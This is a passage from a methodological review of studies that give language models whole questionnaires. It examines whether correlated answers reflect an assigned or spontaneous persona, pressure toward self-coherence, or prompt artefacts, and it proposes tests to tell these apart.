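A more basic limit is that the experimenters chose both the questions and the answers to make the effect as large as possible. The experiment shows that a few yes/no answers *can* carry information about a persona, but not that a model's ordinary, randomly drawn answers do so noticeably. To test this, a researcher could add ten nonsense items to the questionnaire and let the model answer them itself. The researcher would use one set of conversations to find which nonsense answers accompany a preference for novelty, and a second set to test whether those links hold.

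One result doesn't fit a simple pressure to agree with earlier behaviour in the conversation. The experimenters repeated the procedure with Mistral but removed the persona prompt before collecting the nonsense answers, leaving the harmful advice in the conversation. Those answers made later harmful advice *less* likely. Radmard suggests that the model may have become defensive after finding unexplained dangerous advice in its own turns.

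### A rival to commitment, or the way it happens

On one view, pressure to be coherent is a rival to the persona explanation. The model gave its first answer by accident and fitted later answers to it, so their consistency reveals as little about a persona as the students' prices revealed about the value of silence. On the other view, a text predictor can commit to a persona only by reading its earlier answers and continuing as their author would. The abstract of *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* is closer to the second view, since it describes a "drive for self-consistency" as one of the influences on a model's persona.

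Under both views, the first answer is arbitrary, so its arbitrariness can't settle the disagreement. The views differ on how that answer affects later ones. If it affects only the answers to similar questions, pressure to be coherent is a sufficient explanation. If it changes the probability of a whole pattern of answers, the model is doing what commitment requires, even if one could also describe this as the model agreeing with itself.

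| Test | Favours coherence as a rival | Favours coherence as the means of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Graded pairs | Correlation ends at implied or very similar items | Correlation extends to distant items |
| Several weak clues | Only the closest earlier answer matters | Each additional clue improves the prediction |
| "Treat each question afresh" | Correlation between distant items disappears | Most of it remains |
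| Two conflicting planted answers | The first answer wins | Their order makes no difference |
| Nonsense items answered freely | No link to the main items | Links that recur in new conversations |

A model could well show both effects, and the earlier control that attributes the answers to a stranger can roughly separate them. Suppose nine planted answers in the model's own turns raise its chance of choosing novelty on the tenth item from 50% to 80%. When the same nine answers are attributed to a stranger, the model gives a 70% chance that the stranger will choose novelty, up from 50% without them. In log-odds, the shifts are 1.39 and 0.85, so inference about the speaker could account for about 60% of the effect. The rest would be specific to the model's own turns, and the obvious candidate for its cause is an added pressure on the model to agree with itself. This estimate assumes that the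 model predicts strangers as confidently as it continues its own answers. The researcher can check that assumption by comparing the model's predictions with real people's tenth answers.

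## What experiments with whole questionnaires have found

Most researchers who have given language models whole questionnaires wanted to know whether models can stand in for human respondents, so they usually told the model to play a different person in each conversation. These prompts alone can produce correlations between answers, so the correlations should be interpreted carefully.

### Values arranged in a circle

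One experiment had a similar aim to the persona test. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's answers resemble a single person's within one conversation and a population's across many conversations. They used a 57-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, with three items for each of 19 values. Each item describes someone, such as a person who finds it important to take care of those close to them, and the respondent rates from 1 to 6 how much they resemble that person.

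In people, these values form a circle in which neighbours, such as independence and excitement, tend to go together, and opposites, such as independence and conformity, tend to conflict.

The models were GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, all now old. Each model received all 57 items in a single prompt and was run 300 times on each of five versions of that prompt. The basic version contained only the questionnaire's instructions and items. Each of the other four added an instruction to answer as someone who holds a particular value, as someone with a given age, gender, job and hobby, as the subject of a short biography that the model had written, or as someone with a given title and surname.

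Rozen and colleagues correlated the 19 values across runs and drew a map that places strongly correlated values close together. They fitted this map as closely as possible to one from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, then added up the squared distances that remained between each value's two positions. The sum is a misfit score, and a perfect match scores zero.

| Model | Basic prompt, temperature 0 | Basic prompt, temperature 0.7 | Assigned value, temperature 0 | Assigned value, temperature 0.7 |
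|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | undefined | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

With the basic prompt, the models either varied very little between runs or gave inconsistent answers to items about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that one can't treat a model as an individual with a coherent set of values.

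The basic-prompt results at temperature zero are weak evidence for that conclusion. Half the runs used a questionnaire about men and half one about women. At temperature zero, a model should give nearly the same answers every time to the same version, so the 300 runs contain little more than two sets of answers. If there were exactly two sets, any pair of values whose scores both differed between the versions would correlate at +1 or −1. The map would then show how the model responds to "him" and "her". For Gemma 2 27B, some values didn't vary at all, so the score is undefined.

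The runs at 0.7 contain more sampling variation, but they still mix the two versions. The misfit score measures how closely the correlations resemble the human pattern, and is a poor measure of how strong they are. Independent answers would give an arbitrary map and a high misfit, but so would strong, stable personas that combined values in ways people rarely do. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher would need the correlations within each version of the questionnaire and the misfit from shuffled answers.

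### How one sentence can produce the circle

Assigning a value brought all six models much closer to the human pattern. To find out why, Rozen and colleagues averaged the models' scores by each value's distance from the assigned one. The assigned value scored highest, its neighbours came next, and values on the far side of the circle scored lowest. The scores roughly followed a sine curve in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

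The prompt mentioned only one value, so the models must have inferred the rest of the profile from a single sentence. A model would need this ability to infer a persona from its own early answers. But the correlations in this experiment don't show that the models did that, because the curve alone can produce them.

Suppose the assigned value lies at angle $a$ on the circle, and the model scores the value at angle $\theta_i$ as $A\cos(\theta_i - a)$ plus independent noise. If the researchers assign each of the 19 evenly spaced values equally often, the covariance between two values across runs is

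$$\operatorname{Cov}(i,j) = \frac{A^2}{2}\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

The correlation is positive for neighbouring values, zero for values a quarter of the circle apart and negative for opposites, as in the human data. If the noise has a quarter of the variance produced by the curve, neighbouring values correlate at 0.76 and the most distant ones at −0.79. No answer has influenced any other, so these correlations would appear even if each item were asked in a fresh conversation. This is the pooled-prompt artefact described earlier, with 19 prompts instead of two. Correlating answers only among runs with the same assigned value would remove it.

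Rozen and colleagues also gave the two Llama models the items one at a time. The table shows the misfit at temperature zero.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, all at once | Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time | Llama 3.1 70B, all at once | Llama 3.1 70B, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned value | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Demographic description | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Short biography | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
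| Title and surname | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Neither format was consistently better. If the one-at-a-time questions were asked in a single conversation, as the description suggests, the model could see its earlier answers in both formats. The comparison would then test only whether seeing the later questions in advance matters. It also leaves out the basic prompt, where spontaneous commitment would have to appear.

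The one-at-a-time figures also need some caution. For three of the four prompts, both models have the same figures at the two temperatures, to two decimal places, which would be surprising if they came from separate runs.

### How much the profile decides

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured how far an assigned profile determines a model's answers. They selected 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and wrote a profile of each from attributes such as country and personal values. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each respondent, then compared the models' answers with the real person's.

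The same attributes explained 19% of the variance in the real answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Real people with the same profile still disagreed a great deal. When Suchecki and Florès ran the same profile again, the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human variation that the attributes leave unexplained.

The models' answers also varied along fewer independent directions. Suchecki and Florès used the participation ratio, which is

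$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the answers' covariance or correlation matrix. With 15 standardised questions, it is 15 if the answers are uncorrelated and 1 if a single direction explains everything. The value was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

For $k$ standardised questions, the ratio equals $k/(1+(k-1)\,\overline{r^2})$, where $\overline{r^2}$ is the mean squared correlation between questions. If the questions were standardised, the typical correlation between two of them, ignoring its sign, was about 0.20 in people, 0.38 in Gemini and 0.36 in GPT-5-mini. Bang and colleagues found similar excess correlation in simulated voters who answered each question separately, so it can occur even when the model can't see its earlier answers.

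Removing the three most influential attributes from the profiles eliminated about half of the variation that the profiles explained. When Suchecki and Florès removed only the most influential attribute, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. The models seem to answer from whatever part of the profile is closest in meaning to the question.

Any commitment in such data would appear in the small variation between runs of the same profile. For example, a researcher could check whether the simulated person also trusts the police more in runs where they trust politicians slightly more than usual.

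### One call, three calls or twelve

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested newer models and varied what the models could see. In their audit, 37 models played real Lithuanian employees and answered 68 items about their attitudes to change, engagement and performance. In the main runs, each request to a model contained all 68 items.

One of their measures shows how well the answers separate different scales, such as energy at work and absorption in it. It compares the average correlation between items from scales A and B with the average correlation within each scale:

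$$\text{HTMT} = \frac{\bar r_{AB}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{AA}\,\bar r_{BB}}}.$$

If items correlate at 0.50 within each scale and at 0.45 between them, the ratio of the second to the first is 0.90. Researchers usually take a ratio above 0.85 to mean that the two scales aren't measuring distinct things. In the human answers, the ratio exceeded 0.85 for 4 of 12 pairs of scales (33%). In the models' answers, it exceeded 0.85 for 67% of pairs on average, and for 11 of the 12 pairs in two of the models.

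A mixture of a few simple personas would produce poor separation. In the two-persona example, every pair of items correlates at 0.60, so any two groups of items would have a ratio of 1. But profiles that make one simulated employee enthusiastic about everything and another indifferent to everything would have the same effect. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest this explanation, and also that a model may pick a point on the scale early in the call and keep using it.

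Reverse-keyed items provide some evidence against the second explanation. The correlation between raw answers to forward and reverse-keyed items was negative in each of 31 models with repeated runs, averaging −0.52. A model that mainly repeated a digit would have produced positive correlations. The check covers only the two questionnaires that contain both kinds of item, so it can't rule out copying on the engagement and performance questionnaires.

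In a separate test with six models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė added an instruction to answer with a real person's natural variability and to avoid being too consistent. The models used more of the scale, but the similarity between their correlations and the human ones fell only from 0.68 to 0.66. One would expect this if the profiles were producing the pattern. However, the score compares patterns, so it might not change if all the correlations weakened uniformly.

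The most relevant part of the audit compares three formats. Five models answered as each of 30 employees from the audit, with the questions in one call, in three calls split by questionnaire, or in twelve calls with one scale each. Every call began with the employee's profile but didn't include the answers from earlier calls. The table shows how far the average scores moved from those in the single call, in standard deviations of the changes across employees.

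| Model | Three calls | Twelve calls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Repeating a run unchanged gives a shift of about 0.09 with 100 employees, which corresponds to roughly 0.16 with 30. Most of the shifts in the table are therefore larger than chance would produce, although Gemini's are not much larger.

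Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that splitting the questionnaire makes the persona less consistent, but the averages don't show this. If every simulated employee scored 0.3 points higher in the split format, the averages would shift but the correlations would stay the same. The correlations could also disappear without any change in the averages.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė computed the scale-separation figures only for the single call, so they acknowledge that they can't tell whether splitting the questionnaire improves separation. In the twelve-call format, items from the same scale still share a conversation, while items from different scales are linked only by the profile. The share of poorly separated pairs should therefore fall from 67% towards the human 33% if the model's earlier answers blur the scales together, but stay near 67% if the profile is responsible.

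The existing answers would allow a rough version of this comparison. With 30 employees, a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.18, so only averages over many pairs would be informative.

Their repeated runs could support a more direct test. For 30 of the employees, each model answered the whole questionnaire 20 times with the same profile. On the item "I don't like changes", the answers for one profile had a standard deviation of 0.21 on a five-point scale, while the averages for different profiles had a standard deviation of 0.55. The differences between profiles mostly followed one detail, how relevant the person considered recent changes at work. That detail correlated with the models' answers at −0.72 on average, compared with −0.14 for the human answers.

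Subtracting each profile's average from its 20 answers would remove the profile's contribution. If the remaining differences correlated across items, something within the conversation would have to link them. Up to 600 conversations per model should be enough to detect even a weak link, although copying or coherence pressure could still explain it.

### Whether an assigned persona lasts

A long persona test also relies on the persona not fading between the first item and the last. In the second experiment of *Stable Personas*, seven models talked about a typical workday for 18 turns with a partner who only asked simple, neutral questions. The models played people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or had no assigned persona. After turns 6, 12 and 18, they filled in a 12-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three language models that couldn't see the persona instructions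 rated the conversation on an observer's version of the same questionnaire.

| Assigned symptoms | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No persona | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-reports hardly changed, but the symptoms that observers detected in the high and moderate personas declined. For the high-symptom persona, the decline was 5.5 points in GPT 5.1 and 1.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

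A stable self-report is weak evidence that the model kept to the persona throughout the conversation. The model has access to the persona description whenever it fills in the questionnaire, so it can answer from the description.

The decline in observed symptoms also has several possible explanations. The researchers suggest that the topics may have drifted away from situations where symptoms would show, that the passive partner gave the model little to react to, or that the raters judged longer texts differently. Agreement between the raters also fell as the conversations grew longer, from an intraclass correlation of 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18.

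If assigned personas do fade, correlations between answers could decline with distance even in a model that never copies. Attributing the whole decline to copying would then overstate its role. An unassigned persona might instead strengthen over time, because each new answer adds evidence about who is speaking.

The same pattern didn't appear consistently in a follow-up with newer models. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) used five published cases of people with eating disorders whose questionnaire scores were known. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played these patients in nine-exchange conversations and completed the questionnaire after every third exchange.

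Self-reported symptoms rose by 0.08 to 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6 in four of the five models. The observers' ratings fell for GPT 5.4, rose along with the self-reports for Gemini and DeepSeek, and fell faster than the self-reports for GPT OSS. The observers rated each block of three exchanges separately, so a change in how they judge longer texts can't explain these trends. But the trends are uncertain because the observers agreed poorly with one another, with intraclass correlations between 0.14 and 0.43 in a related experiment with single narratives.

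The personas in that related experiment would be difficult to use in a correlation test. Haase and colleagues gave each patient's description to six models in 50 separate runs. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 answers were identical.

The models' answers were consistent but inaccurate, with average scores 0.7 to 1.8 points above the real patients' scores. The models distinguished between cases on behaviour such as restricting food, but gave nearly maximum scores for distress about weight and body shape, however severe the case was.

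The amount of detail in the prompts also made little difference, explaining about 1% of the variation in scores. Some prompts contained a full case history, while others gave only the diagnosis, age, gender, body mass index and frequency of behaviours such as bingeing. A short description was enough for the models to fill in a whole profile, as a single value was in the experiment by Rozen and colleagues. Here the profile looks like a stereotype of a severe case.

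### Runs with no assigned persona

Conditions in which researchers gave the model no particular person to play come closest to a persona test. In *Stable Personas*, models without a persona reported almost as many ADHD symptoms as those assigned the moderate persona, but observers detected very few. The self-reports were almost as steady as those of the assigned personas, but they bore little relation to how the models described their workdays. Stable questionnaire answers therefore may not carry over to anything else the model writes.

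Haase and colleagues also ran their questionnaire without a persona. Across all the models, the scores covered nearly the whole scale, mainly because the models differed from one another. Answers pooled across models could therefore easily show strong correlations even if each model had only one persona.

The no-profile runs by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė give more encouraging, though indirect, evidence. They asked each model to answer all 68 items in one call as a generic Lithuanian employee, so nothing in the prompt should have varied from run to run. They then scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its answers matched human ones, combining distributions, correlations, reliability, links between the three main scales and differences between groups.

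On average, the score was 0.18 higher with full profiles than without any. But for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 nano, the difference was at most 0.02. Every model scored at least 0.586 with full profiles, so these three must have scored at least 0.57 without them. The artificial respondents described earlier, whose answers were independent, scored only 0.444, even though they matched the human distributions almost perfectly. The three models matched the distributions less well, at least when they had profiles, so their higher scores almost certainly required some correlation between answers.

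This is probably the best evidence in these studies that answers can correlate without an assigned persona, but it doesn't show that a persona was responsible. If most runs gave nearly identical answers, a few unusual ones could have produced the correlation. The model's earlier answers also stayed in its context throughout the call, so it may have copied them or made later answers consistent with them. The fixed order of items makes it hard to use the distance between items to tell these explanations apart.

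The table compares the four conditions with what a persona test requires.

| Study | Instruction | What else differed between the runs | What a persona test would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozen and colleagues | Answer the questionnaire | Half the runs described men and half described women | Correlations within each version, and each item in a fresh conversation |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | Answer as a generic Lithuanian employee | Nothing, by design | Items in random order, and each item in a fresh conversation |
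| *Stable Personas* | Describe a workday, with no persona | The model, and the course of the conversation | Correlations between items, separately for each model |
| Haase and colleagues | Answer with no persona | The model | Correlations between items, separately for each model |

None of the four studies combines an identical prompt, items chosen because their answers vary between runs, a baseline that asks items in separate conversations, and controls for both copying and pressure to be coherent. The no-profile runs by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė would need the fewest changes to meet these conditions. A researcher could start with the three models whose scores barely depended on the profile, check which of the 68 items get different answers between runs, and ask those items again in random order, both within one conversation and in separate ones.
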